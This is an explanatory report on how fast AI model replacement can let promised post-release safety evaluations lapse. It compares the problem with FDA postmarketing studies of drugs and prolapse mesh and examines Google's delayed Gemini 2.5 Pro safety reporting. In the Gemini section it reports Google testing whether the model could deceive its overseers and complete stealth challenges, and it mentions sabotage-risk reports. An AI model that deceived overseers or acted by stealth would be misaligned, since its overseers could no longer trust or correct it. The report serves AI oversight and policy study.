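# How rapid AI model replacement can make postponed safety evaluations moot

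## What happens to a promised safety test when the model is replaced

A deferred evaluation is a safety test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the report of one, that the developer postpones until after releasing the model. Developers of the largest models usually test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results, but they sometimes release a model before finishing this work and promise to complete it later. The big companies now release new versions every few weeks or months, so the next model can arrive before the promised work on the last one is done. That work may then stop without anyone deciding to end it.

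The best reply to this worry is that little is lost if the new version gets its own test. That reply is weaker if many people still use the old version or if nobody tests the new one.

### Safety evaluations and model cards

A safety evaluation tests, under controlled conditions, what harm a model could do or help a person do. Google ran several kinds on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model it released in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), automated checks measured how often the model broke Google's content rules and how often it refused harmless requests. Specialists from outside the development team tried to provoke bad behaviour by hand, a practice known as red teaming. Google also tested whether the model reached any of its "critical capability levels", which are thresholds of dangerous ability in fields such as hacking, the manipulation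 of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model reached none of them, but it did reach a lower alert threshold in hacking and in the weapons field.

Developers publish these results in a model card, which Anthropic and OpenAI call a system card. Google DeepMind's index of its cards, *Model cards*, defines them as structured overviews of how Google designed and evaluated a model. Each recent Flash card opens with a notice that Google may update the card, for instance to add evaluations. Google can therefore publish a card on release day with tests missing and add them later.

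Lack of time is the most obvious reason to postpone a safety test. Some outside testers told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to the model and soon hit its usage cap, and the larger tests need a lot of expensive computing. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A developer racing its rivals has little reason to delay a release for testers who depend on its goodwill.

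Developers can have good reasons to postpone a safety test. Long reports take time to write, and some kinds of misuse may only show up once many people have the model. A short delay does little damage. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it had committed to a sabotage risk report, on the danger that a model might undermine the people and systems it works for. The report came out five days later, on 10 February, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Delay becomes a problem when it lasts about as long as the model remains the newest version.

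### How a promise lapses

The sequence runs roughly like this:

1. A developer releases a model with some of the safety work unfinished or unpublished.
2. It promises the rest, perhaps without giving a date.
3. Before that work is complete, it releases a newer version.
4. Testers, computing time and public interest go to the newer version. Customers follow, in some cases because the developer sends their requests there automatically.
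5. Nobody finishes the old test, and nobody announces its cancellation.

This is a lapse because the developer says nothing in the last step. If it had written "we have dropped the test of the old model because the new one replaces it", it would have made a decision that outsiders could dispute. When the test simply lapses, outsiders have no decision to dispute and, if the promise had no date, they cannot point to a day on which the developer broke it.

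A team can leave a promised test undone without acting in bad faith. With a fixed number of testers, it would probably test the newer model that customers are moving to instead of the one they are leaving, and would often be right to. But then someone else has to keep track of the old promise. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public record of each outstanding drug study, but a promise made in a model card or press statement isn't entered in any such record.

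### Superseded, retired and out of use

A "replaced" model may be superseded, retired or out of use. A developer supersedes a model by releasing a newer version, even if it still offers the old one, and retires a model when it stops serving it. A model goes out of use when no one runs a copy anymore. These events can be more than a year apart.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, according to endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained table of software lifetimes. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, almost thirteen months after its successor came out, and customers can use it until then. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped being the newest Opus model in April 2026, but Anthropic will not retire it before 5 February 2027, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

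A single model can also have several retirement dates. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.6 on 1 September 2026, at least five months before Anthropic could retire it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives 19 November 2026 as the retirement date on that platform, with a footnote that models may remain accessible afterwards through Google's separate developer service.

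Formal retirement does not always end a model's use either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The company has committed to preserving its models' weights (the trained parameters needed to run them) and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI may in some cases sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model it has shut down.

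A model can gain users after it has been superseded. On 8 October 2026 Google withdrew two Flash models from its developer service. It began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the newest, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, which it had superseded eight weeks earlier. Anyone who had shelved a test of 3.6 Flash in August because they thought the model was on its way out would have failed to anticipate these new users.

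A test result that arrives after a newer version appears can no longer affect the decision to release the old model, but it can still lead the developer to add safeguards, warn customers or withdraw the model early. OpenAI, for example, promises at least six months' warning before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. A result can still matter after retirement, because some customers may have special access, companies may have downloaded their own copies, or the developer may plan to bring the model back. The test can protect people until the last copy has gone out of use. After that, its findings might still apply to later models built on the old one, but testers can examine those directly.

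### When a test is moot

An evaluation is moot when its result could no longer change any decision. In law, a court will normally dismiss a case as moot if later events mean that a ruling could no longer give anyone effective relief.

American courts nevertheless hear some such disputes if they are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The idea goes back to *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), in which a company with port terminals at Galveston, Texas, challenged a temporary order from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The order expired before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, but the Court decided the case anyway because such orders tend to recur and should not escape challenge just because they are short-lived. The law firm Severson summarises the modern test as requiring that the action be inherently short-lived and that there be a reasonable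 expectation that the same party will face it again.

A model that is the newest for three weeks fits the description rather well, and its developer will almost certainly release another. The analogy is a good reason to ask why a promised test never appeared, even after the model is gone, because the developer can do the same thing with the next one. It is a weaker reason to run the old test. A ruling on an expired order settles the law for the next order, but one model's result is only indirect evidence about its successor, which may have abilities the old model lacked.

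### The arithmetic of release dates

Suppose a test result appears T days after a model's release, including any wait before testing starts, and the next version arrives G days after that same release. The result applies to the current model only if G is greater than T, and then only for G − T days.

Google's Flash models of 2026 show how quickly one model can follow another. Google DeepMind dates their model cards 19 May (3.5 Flash), 21 July (3.6), 13 August (3.7) and 2 September (3.8). These are the dates of each card's latest update, so a later revision would have hidden the original date. But Google's developer release notes give the same dates for the models' general release, so it seems safe to conclude that each card came out with its model rather than after it.

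Take a test of 20 business days, the length that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers as a guideline. Begun on 21 July, when 3.6 Flash came out, it ends on 18 August. By then 3.7 Flash has been available for five days. The same test of 3.7 Flash, begun on 13 August, ends on 10 September, eight days after the release of 3.8. Had the testers started with 3.5 Flash on 19 May, they would have finished on 16 June with five weeks to spare. (Public holidays would push some of these dates back by a day.)

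For Anthropic's Opus line, the earliest possible retirement date is one year after release. Anthropic gives both dates for Opus 4.6, and the other Opus release dates are calculated by subtracting a year from the earliest retirement date. OpenAI's release dates come from its *Changelog* up to August 2026 and from endoflife.date after that. The dates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. The table lists Hydrogen as the successor to 3.8 Flash because Google published guidance for moving from one to the other.

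| Model | Released (2026) | Next version | Days between | Days left after a 28-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 3.6 Flash, 21 July | 63 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 23 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 3.8 Flash, 2 September | 20 | −8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 12 November | 71 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November | 28 | 0 |
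| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Opus 5, 24 July | 57 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Opus 5.5, 22 September | 60 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | GPT-5.5, 24 April | 50 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 76 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | 75 | 47 |
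| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | 7 | −21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November | 49 | 21 |

In ten of these fourteen intervals, a four-week test that began on release day would have finished before the next release. For Gemini 4 Argon, the result would have arrived on the day of the next release, and for GPT-6 Sol, three weeks after it. So fast replacement alone does not usually make a four-week test moot. But if the testers begin four weeks after release, the result comes on day 56, and only seven of the fourteen intervals are long enough.

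The pace also varies within a company. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its larger and more capable line, on 19 February 2026 and did not release a successor until Gemini 4 Argon in October, nearly eight months later. TNW's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) noted that Google had released three Flash models in six weeks but had not updated the Pro line since early in the year.

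### When the new version gets its own test

There are good reasons to test the newest model and drop the promised test of the old one. Most users will move to the newest model, which is usually more capable and therefore more likely to cross a dangerous threshold. Developers do often test new versions promptly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day of the model's release and describes evaluations that the company ran beforehand. Google fully assessed 3.7 Flash against its capability thresholds only three weeks after releasing 3.6.

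But 3.7 was the only one of the four Flash models to get that full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) rely on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with additional testing for hacking, and its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for 3.7 Flash. This use of one version's results as evidence about another, called carry-over, may well be reasonable here, since Google first judged that the later models had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant fields. It still weakens the reply, because skipping the old model's test is harmless only if someone fully tests a similar enough model. If Google had postponed the assessment of 3.7 Flash and then let it lapse, it would have had no 3.7 results to apply to 3.8.

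A newer version is also not necessarily safer in every respect. In automated tests of safety across multiple languages, 3.8 Flash scored 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7. Google DeepMind calls this a slight regression, and its reviewers judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or minor cases. Finding the regression required a comparison with the old model. Google can rerun its old models after withdrawing them, but outside researchers cannot, and Anthropic lists the loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models. Testing the new version also does not protect people who keep using the old one.

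### The comparison with drugs

Regulators have long let companies sell some drugs on condition that they complete postmarketing studies later. This precedent may be a useful guide for AI models, though its relevance is disputed. A drug stays the same compound, is typically on sale for years, and can be recalled by its maker. AI models are said to differ in all three ways, but each of these differences is open to question.

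Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A late test of an open-weight model could therefore be useless, because nobody can act on it by withdrawing the model. Or it could be worth more than a late test of a hosted model (one that runs only on the company's servers), because people may go on running the downloaded copies for years and could at least add their own safeguards.

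The release dates clearly show a faster cycle, but GPT-5 will have served customers for sixteen months when it is shut down, which is ample time for most studies. Should a late test be due by the release of the next version or by the end of the model's use? Drug makers also withdraw products before studies are finished, so what happens to those studies?

A model's identity is the hardest of these to judge from outside the company. Developers give many models a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, for one version, or snapshot, that should stay fixed. Other names are aliases, which the provider can point at different snapshots over time. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a newer snapshot on 24 June 2026 and again on 6 August. If a developer promises to test a model and gives only an alias, it is unclear which snapshot it must test and how outsiders could know that it tested the right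 one.

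## Drug and surgical mesh studies after a product leaves the market

Drug makers sometimes withdraw a product before they finish the studies they owe on it. In the United States, the company still owes each study until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases it from that study in writing. Medical device makers have a similar duty, but it does not always lead to a study. In 2012 the FDA began ordering studies of surgical mesh used to repair prolapse, and most of the manufacturers then stopped selling it.

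### How the FDA closes a drug study

Each postmarketing study of a drug belongs to a numbered application for a named product. According to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, anyone can search a database by the drug's name or active ingredient to see which studies the maker owes, their status and, in most cases, when the final reports are due. The company reports progress every year, and the FDA updates the database every three months.

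A study has one of seven statuses. Five of them count as open, and the company must keep reporting on a study while it is open. "Pending", "ongoing" and "delayed" have roughly their ordinary meanings, except that the FDA measures delay against the original schedule, not a revised one. "Submitted" means the FDA has the final report but has not yet ruled on it. "Terminated" means the company ended the study early and has not sent in a final report.

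The FDA closes a study as "fulfilled" when the final report satisfies the agency, or as "released" when the study is "either no longer feasible or would no longer provide useful information". The second ground for release is very close to mootness, but the company cannot release itself from the study. The FDA's *Responsibilities for Tracking, Monitoring, and Communicating the Status of Postmarketing Requirements* (2026), an internal procedure for the agency's drug centre, sets staff a goal of reviewing release requests within 60 days. Staff send a letter to any company that misses a deadline without contacting the agency.

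For drugs, then, the FDA decides whether a study is moot and records that decision. It displays released studies for no more than a year, so outsiders have limited time to see the decision. The decision can also come very late. A 2007 law requires the agency to review, every year, the studies that were already open when the law passed and determine which ones to revise or eliminate. The FDA has done this at least fifteen times.

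### What a recall can do

In a recall, a company removes a product from the market or corrects a fault in it. Companies start most recalls themselves. The FDA can order a medical device recall if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. For most drugs, it can ask for a recall but has had no general power to order one. The main exceptions are biological products, such as vaccines, and controlled substances, such as opioids.

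A recall can bring back unused products, but not a pill that someone has swallowed, and it can bring back an implant only if a surgeon takes it out. It doesn't necessarily end sales either. In February 2018, Boston Scientific recalled its Uphold LITE prolapse mesh because the stitches supplied with it could break or detach. The recall covered 24,126 units worldwide, according to RecallCheck's *Uphold LITE w/ Capio SLIM*, and the product was still on sale a year later.

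Removing an implant can also do more harm than leaving it in. The FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Repair of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2019) quotes advice from two American medical societies against removing mesh from women without symptoms, because removal is more likely to cause problems than to prevent them. After a recall, these women would still need to know how the mesh performs over time.

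### The mesh orders

In pelvic organ prolapse, weakened tissue lets the bladder, uterus or another organ drop out of place. A surgeon can repair it with stitches and the woman's own tissue (native tissue repair) or insert a mesh through the vagina to add support. The FDA cleared these meshes as equivalent to products already on the market, and their makers did not supply original clinical studies. By 2011 the agency had received thousands of reports of problems with mesh for prolapse and urinary incontinence. In July of that year, it warned that serious complications of prolapse mesh were not rare and that mesh was not clearly more effective than repair without it.

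In January 2012 the FDA started ordering manufacturers of surgical mesh for prolapse to compare it with native tissue repair, either by assigning women to one operation at random or by following two groups in parallel. It used section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows it to require studies of certain devices after they go on sale, including implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year. The FDA wanted to know whether the prolapse had returned on examination, whether the woman had symptoms, whether she had needed more treatment and what complications she had suffered. It asked for these measurements every six months for two years and again at 36 months.

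The FDA gives different counts of its orders in different documents. In its dated history of the case, it counts 95 orders to 34 manufacturers of prolapse mesh as of 17 February 2013, plus 14 orders to seven makers of mini-slings, which are small meshes for urinary incontinence. In its 2019 summary, it counts 131 orders to 34 manufacturers for prolapse mesh alone. Including the mini-slings would raise the earlier count to only 109. The FDA does not explain the difference in either document, but it probably sent further orders to companies that already had at least one, since the number of manufacturers did not change. However, MassDevice, a trade publication, reported that the agency dated all 131 orders to 2012. The later total is the better one to use, but it is uncertain when all the orders were sent.

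### Most of the makers leave

After receiving their orders, most manufacturers chose to stop selling prolapse mesh. By February 2019 only four studies, covering five devices, were still running. Boston Scientific was studying Uphold LITE and Xenform, a mesh made from bovine tissue. Coloplast was studying two versions of its Restorelle DirectFix mesh, and ACell was studying Matristem. Matristem and one of the Coloplast meshes were already off the market.

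Fewer than 127 separate studies may have disappeared, because the FDA can let a manufacturer combine several orders for similar devices. The study orders were also probably not the only reason manufacturers left. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* describes class actions that injured patients had brought over surgical meshes. In 2014 the FDA also proposed moving prolapse mesh into its highest risk class. It did so in 2016, giving manufacturers until 5 July 2018 to apply for full approval with clinical evidence. A company that doubted its mesh would be approved therefore had good reason to withdraw it, even without a study order.

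However, federal regulations (eCFR) require a manufacturer to continue a device study under its approved plan even if it no longer sells the device. The FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022) says that the agency considers each request to stop a study individually and is less likely to agree if the device is a long-term implant.

Whether a mesh study survived seems to have depended heavily on whether the company left the market before or after it began enrolling women. The regulation refers to an approved plan, and a company that left soon after getting its order may not have had one, let alone any patients to follow. This may be why so few of the studies survived. It would also explain why the two devices that had gone off sale by 2019 still had studies in progress.

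Under its current guidance, the FDA can also put the requirement for a device study on "hold" before the study starts if, for example, the company has stopped selling the device but has not withdrawn the regulatory submission that the study order relates to. The company must do the study once the reason for the hold no longer applies. The FDA can also end the requirement altogether, for instance because the questions behind it are no longer relevant. Confusingly, it calls such a device study "terminated", the word it uses for a drug study that the company has abandoned but is still required to do.

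Outsiders can follow device studies in a public list much like the one for drugs. In April 2026 the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* had 22 active orders, none of them for prolapse mesh. Twelve were delayed and one was noncompliant. One active order, from 2016, was for a study of Essure, a permanent birth control implant that Bayer stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2018. The list lets outsiders see when studies are late, though it evidently doesn't make companies finish them on time.

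### The results that came after the sales ban

In February 2019 a panel of outside experts advised the FDA that prolapse mesh should work better than native tissue repair at 36 months and be about as safe. According to the FDA, Boston Scientific gave the panel interim data from its two studies, including a 12-month safety comparison for Uphold LITE. The unfinished studies were therefore already part of the debate over whether the mesh should stay on sale.

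On 16 April 2019, the FDA refused to approve the last three prolapse meshes on the market and ordered Boston Scientific and Coloplast to stop selling them immediately. The Uphold LITE study had finished enrolling women at the end of 2016, so its last 36-month visits were not due until the end of 2019, more than eight months after the ban. The FDA required both companies to keep following the women already enrolled.

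*Transvaginal Mesh Compared With Native Tissue Repair for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Kahn, Varner and colleagues, 2022) reported the Uphold LITE results. The study compared 225 women who received the mesh with 485 who had native tissue repair, 421 of whom came from a separate patient registry. It was not randomised, and each of its 27 sites enrolled women for only one of the two operations. The women who received mesh were older on average, and 65% of them had already had a hysterectomy, compared with 30% of the others. To adjust the comparison for such differences, the researchers divided the women into five groups by how likely someone with their characteristics was to receive mesh.

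| Uphold LITE study, 36 months | Mesh | Native tissue repair |
|---|---|---|
| Success by the FDA's definition | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| Success by the investigators' stricter definition | 83.6% | 72.7% |
| Serious complications | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Any complication from the device or operation | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Women lost to follow-up | 24% | 17% |

By the FDA's definition, mesh did 6.5 percentage points better after adjustment (90% confidence interval −0.2 to 13.2). The study therefore showed that mesh was not worse by more than its 12-point margin, but narrowly failed to show that mesh was better (p = 0.056).

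The investigators thought the FDA's definition of success was too easy to meet, because it included a prolapse that reached the hymen but went no further, and a woman could join the study with a prolapse of that size. They added a stricter definition, under which the mesh was superior, with an adjusted lead of 10.6 points. But Boston Scientific paid for the study and supplied the statistical analysis, and nearly a quarter of the mesh group missed the final visit. The investigators used statistical estimates for missing outcomes. When they counted only women with 36-month data, the mesh's lead by the FDA's definition fell to 4.3 points.

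*Transvaginal mesh versus native tissue repair* (Sokol, Tu and colleagues, 2024) found no such advantage. The study, which was also not randomised, ran at 49 sites in North America, Europe and Australia. Prolapse returned within 36 months in 26.7% of women with mesh and 27.0% of those without.

Mesh can also wear through the vaginal wall, a risk that native tissue repair does not carry. In the Uphold LITE study this happened to 11 women, or 4.9% of those with mesh, and the researchers classed one of the cases as serious. They contrast the 4.9% rate with 12% in an earlier review, which included studies of heavier meshes.

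The FDA announced the final results of both Boston Scientific studies in August 2021 and of Coloplast's in October 2022, almost eleven years after the first orders. Both times, it concluded that the mesh had worked about as well as native tissue repair and had been about as safe over 36 months, but that because the mesh could become exposed or erode, its benefits still did not outweigh its risks. In 2022, the FDA also said it had reviewed all the final results from the prolapse orders. Its history of the case lists no results from ACell's study, which was under way in 2019 and may have ended without a final report.

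### Whether the late results were worth having

The studies were not moot, because they could have changed the decision even though the results did not bring the mesh back. The panel had asked for mesh to be superior at 36 months, and Uphold LITE narrowly missed that standard by the FDA's definition of success. With a slightly better result, Boston Scientific would have had a reasonable case for applying again.

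Kahn and colleagues argue that three years may have been too short, and point to a randomised trial in which the same mesh did better than native tissue repair after five years. Whether the FDA was right to end sales is still debatable, and some of the evidence comes from studies that continued after sales ended.

Women who already had the mesh needed the results whether or not it stayed on sale, because they and their doctors had to decide how closely to watch for complications and what to do if any occurred. Most of the complications in the Uphold LITE study occurred in the first six months, which is fairly reassuring for someone who has had the mesh for two years without problems. But other researchers, quoted by MassDevice, concluded from their own data that the risk of complications "does not diminish over time" and that women with mesh need close follow-up. A 36-month study cannot show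 what happens after ten years, but it is much more useful than one that ends when sales are banned.

The mini-sling studies were also late, but more obviously useful. In 2011, the FDA's advisers thought it was unclear how mini-slings compared with full-sized slings. In April 2024, after reviewing the final reports, the FDA concluded that mini-slings were as effective over 36 months and had similar complications. Surgeons could still choose between the two, so findings that took twelve years could still inform that choice.

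### Are devices a closer precedent than drugs?

Unlike drugs, devices often change while they are on sale. Boston Scientific sold a denser mesh called Uphold before Uphold LITE, and the FDA treats the two as different products. Even so, when the agency reviewed the published research for its 2019 panel, it included studies of earlier versions of the meshes then on sale. In doing so, it carried evidence over from older products to newer ones, as it had when it first cleared prolapse mesh.

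Heart implants have changed even more often. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and cardiac resynchronisation devices, which help the two sides of the heart beat together. A manufacturer that wants to change one of these devices usually applies for a supplement to the existing approval rather than a new approval. From 1979 to 2012, the FDA granted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original approval.

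Many of those supplements were minor, but 37% involved a change to the device's design. Excluding manufacturing-only changes, each approval gained an average of 2.6 supplements a year, or about one every 20 weeks. That is slower than the pace of AI model releases, but much closer to it than the pace of any changes to a drug's compound. Of 64 supplements of one major type that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2012, only 15 included new clinical evidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*, most new heart implants in use reached patients as changes to devices that the FDA had already approved.

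This approach could be useful for AI evaluations. A regulator could accept old results after a minor update and ask for new ones after a major change. But the regulator would have to know about each change, as the FDA does when a manufacturer applies for a supplement. It would also need a reliable way to tell versions apart, because an AI company can change a model without changing its name. By contrast, AccessGUDID's *Uphold™ LITE*, an entry in the official register of device identifiers, still shows the device's own number and lists the product as no longer in commercial distribution.

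Devices are a poorer guide to what happens when a product is withdrawn. A company can switch off a hosted AI model, unlike a mesh inside a patient, so a late test of a hosted model protects fewer people. Downloaded copies of open-weight models are more like the mesh. A four-week test can also finish during the life of most AI models, whereas the FDA wanted to know how women were doing three years after surgery, a wait that no manufacturer could have shortened.

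AI developers also have much less to lose than mesh makers did by leaving a study unfinished. A mesh maker that avoided a study by quitting the market gave up its sales of that mesh, while an AI developer that replaces a model before finishing its test usually keeps the customers.

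## Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro: safety reports that followed release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without publishing any results from its safety tests. No regulator kept a list of the company's outstanding safety reports, as the FDA does for drug studies, so reporters, campaigners and eventually British lawmakers asked for the missing report. Google published its results in stages over the next three months and released a new version of the model partway through.

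The results on dangerous abilities probably came out about a week before the new version. Google then relied on them for the new version as well, and repeated only some of the hacking tests.

### From the March release to the June report

Google first called the model Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Anyone could use it for free from the first day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline of the case by the activist group PauseAI.

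Google gave two explanations for the missing model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental".

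Both explanations could be true, but the second gives Google far more discretion. Saying a report is forthcoming commits Google to publishing one, though not by any particular date. If experimental models need no model card, Google doesn't have to publish one until it drops the "experimental" label, and only Google decides when to do that.

| Date (2025) | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
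| 25 March | Google releases 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25) | – |
| 16 April | First model card | 22 days |
| 28 April | Revised card, with a mention of outside testers | 34 days |
| 6 May | New version, 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06) | 42 days |
| 9 May | Card revised again to cover both versions | 45 days |
| June | General release and technical report | 10–14 weeks |

Google called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the April card, but in the May card it went back to calling that model Experimental and used "Preview" for the new version. Neither card gives an end date for the March model, so it is unclear how long people kept using it.

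### What Google had pledged

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessments. They also agreed to be open about how they carry out these promises, unless that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. None of these promises includes a deadline for publication.

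Google had made an earlier, more specific pledge at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Under the terms Nolan and Kahn quote, the report should include the safety evaluations and, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them, the results on dangerous capabilities. Google advertised 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it is hard to see how the model could fall outside this pledge. But the quoted terms do not require Google to publish the report on the day of release.

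In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the delay, the thin first model card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

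Google can reasonably defend the delay, since the Seoul commitments require a company to assess a model before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then. Its defence on outside testers is weaker. In April it had not answered Fortune's direct questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Its August statement, five months after release, named the British institute but gave no dates for the testing.

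The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. These changes would make it much easier to tell whether Google had kept its commitments. Other companies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the paper found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them.

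### The April and May cards compared

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was about six pages long when published on 16 April. The 9 May revision has 17 pages, and most of the extra length covers dangerous capabilities.

| | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Versions covered | 03-25 | 03-25 and 05-06 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Listed, without results | Results in four fields |
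| Separate reports on dangerous capabilities | Promised, "including one coming soon" | Not mentioned |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Mentioned, without names or results |
| Text safety violations, 03-25* | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Image safety violations, 03-25* | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Following instructions safely, 03-25* | +12.6 | +4.3 |

*Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points.

The last three rows compare the same two models, yet the scores differ considerably. Google explains that it had improved its automated tests and that the results are not directly comparable with earlier cards. Someone who read only the April card would have thought the March model was clearly safer with images than 1.5 Pro. By May, most of that advantage had disappeared, although the model had not changed.

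A smaller difference in wording between the April and May cards may matter more. In the April card, Google wrote that it ran its evaluations "prior to release," including those under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for detecting dangerous abilities. If that is accurate, Google postponed the report but not the tests. But the May card omits that phrase, and neither card gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests.

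Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected in April that Google had not finished testing. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he also considered that Google might have a new policy of withholding results until a model was available to all its users. The May card makes such a policy less likely, because Google published the dangerous-capability results before the general release in June. The card does not show whether testing was unfinished in April.

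The results for the March model covered four fields. On biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave detailed and accurate answers but did not consistently or completely help users through the most difficult stages. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google also tested whether the model could do AI research and deceive its overseers. The model solved 2 of 5 challenges that required stealth and 2 of 11 that required it to understand and act on its own situation. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level in any field.

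These results were probably already in the 28 April revision. PauseAI reports that Google first mentioned "third party external testers" then, and the phrase appears in the weapons section of the May card. In May, Google also corrected an earlier score for AI research, so it must have already published one. If this dating is right, the results came late, 34 days after the March model's release, but people were still using that model because the next version was eight days away.

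### The report that was "coming soon"

Google does not appear to have published a separate report on 2.5 Pro's dangerous capabilities. It put the results in the model card, and apparently in the June technical report too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how companies test for such capabilities, cites both a card and the technical report for what seem to be 2.5 Pro's hacking results.

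Two other publications could loosely count as the promised report. By 9 May, Google researchers had published a paper on the new versions of the stealth and situational awareness tests, but it covers only one of the four fields. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* is the kind of separate report Google had described, but it came out in November 2025, seven months after the promise, and is about a different model.

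The evaluation did not lapse, but the promise of a separate report on it probably did. Google never said which model the report would cover, so it is hard to prove that the company broke its word. The May card has footnotes about a change of model names and a reordered table, but none about the missing promise. Google may have felt that expanding the card kept the promise, which would be a fair position, but outsiders can only guess.

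### How Google carried results over to the May version

The card's results table lists the 6 May version as "N/A" for weapons, AI research and deception. Google repeated only some of its hacking tests. It reran its automated checks for harmful content and assessed the new version for child safety.

Google had a stated method for deciding which dangerous-capability tests to repeat:

1. For each danger, it defines a critical capability level, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards.
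2. It sets an alert threshold well below that level.
3. It tests a model. If the model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, Google prepares a response, which includes more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.
5. It also tests again if a model's abilities make an exceptional jump.

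The third step depends on what Google calls "approximate continuity", the assumption that abilities grow gradually enough for regular testing to catch a dangerous model in time. This is safe only if abilities grow less between rounds of tests than the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Suppose the threshold is 60, the critical level is 80, and a model scores just below 60. A gain of 15 points before the next tests would leave its successor below the critical level, but a gain of 25 could take the successor past it before anyone tested it.

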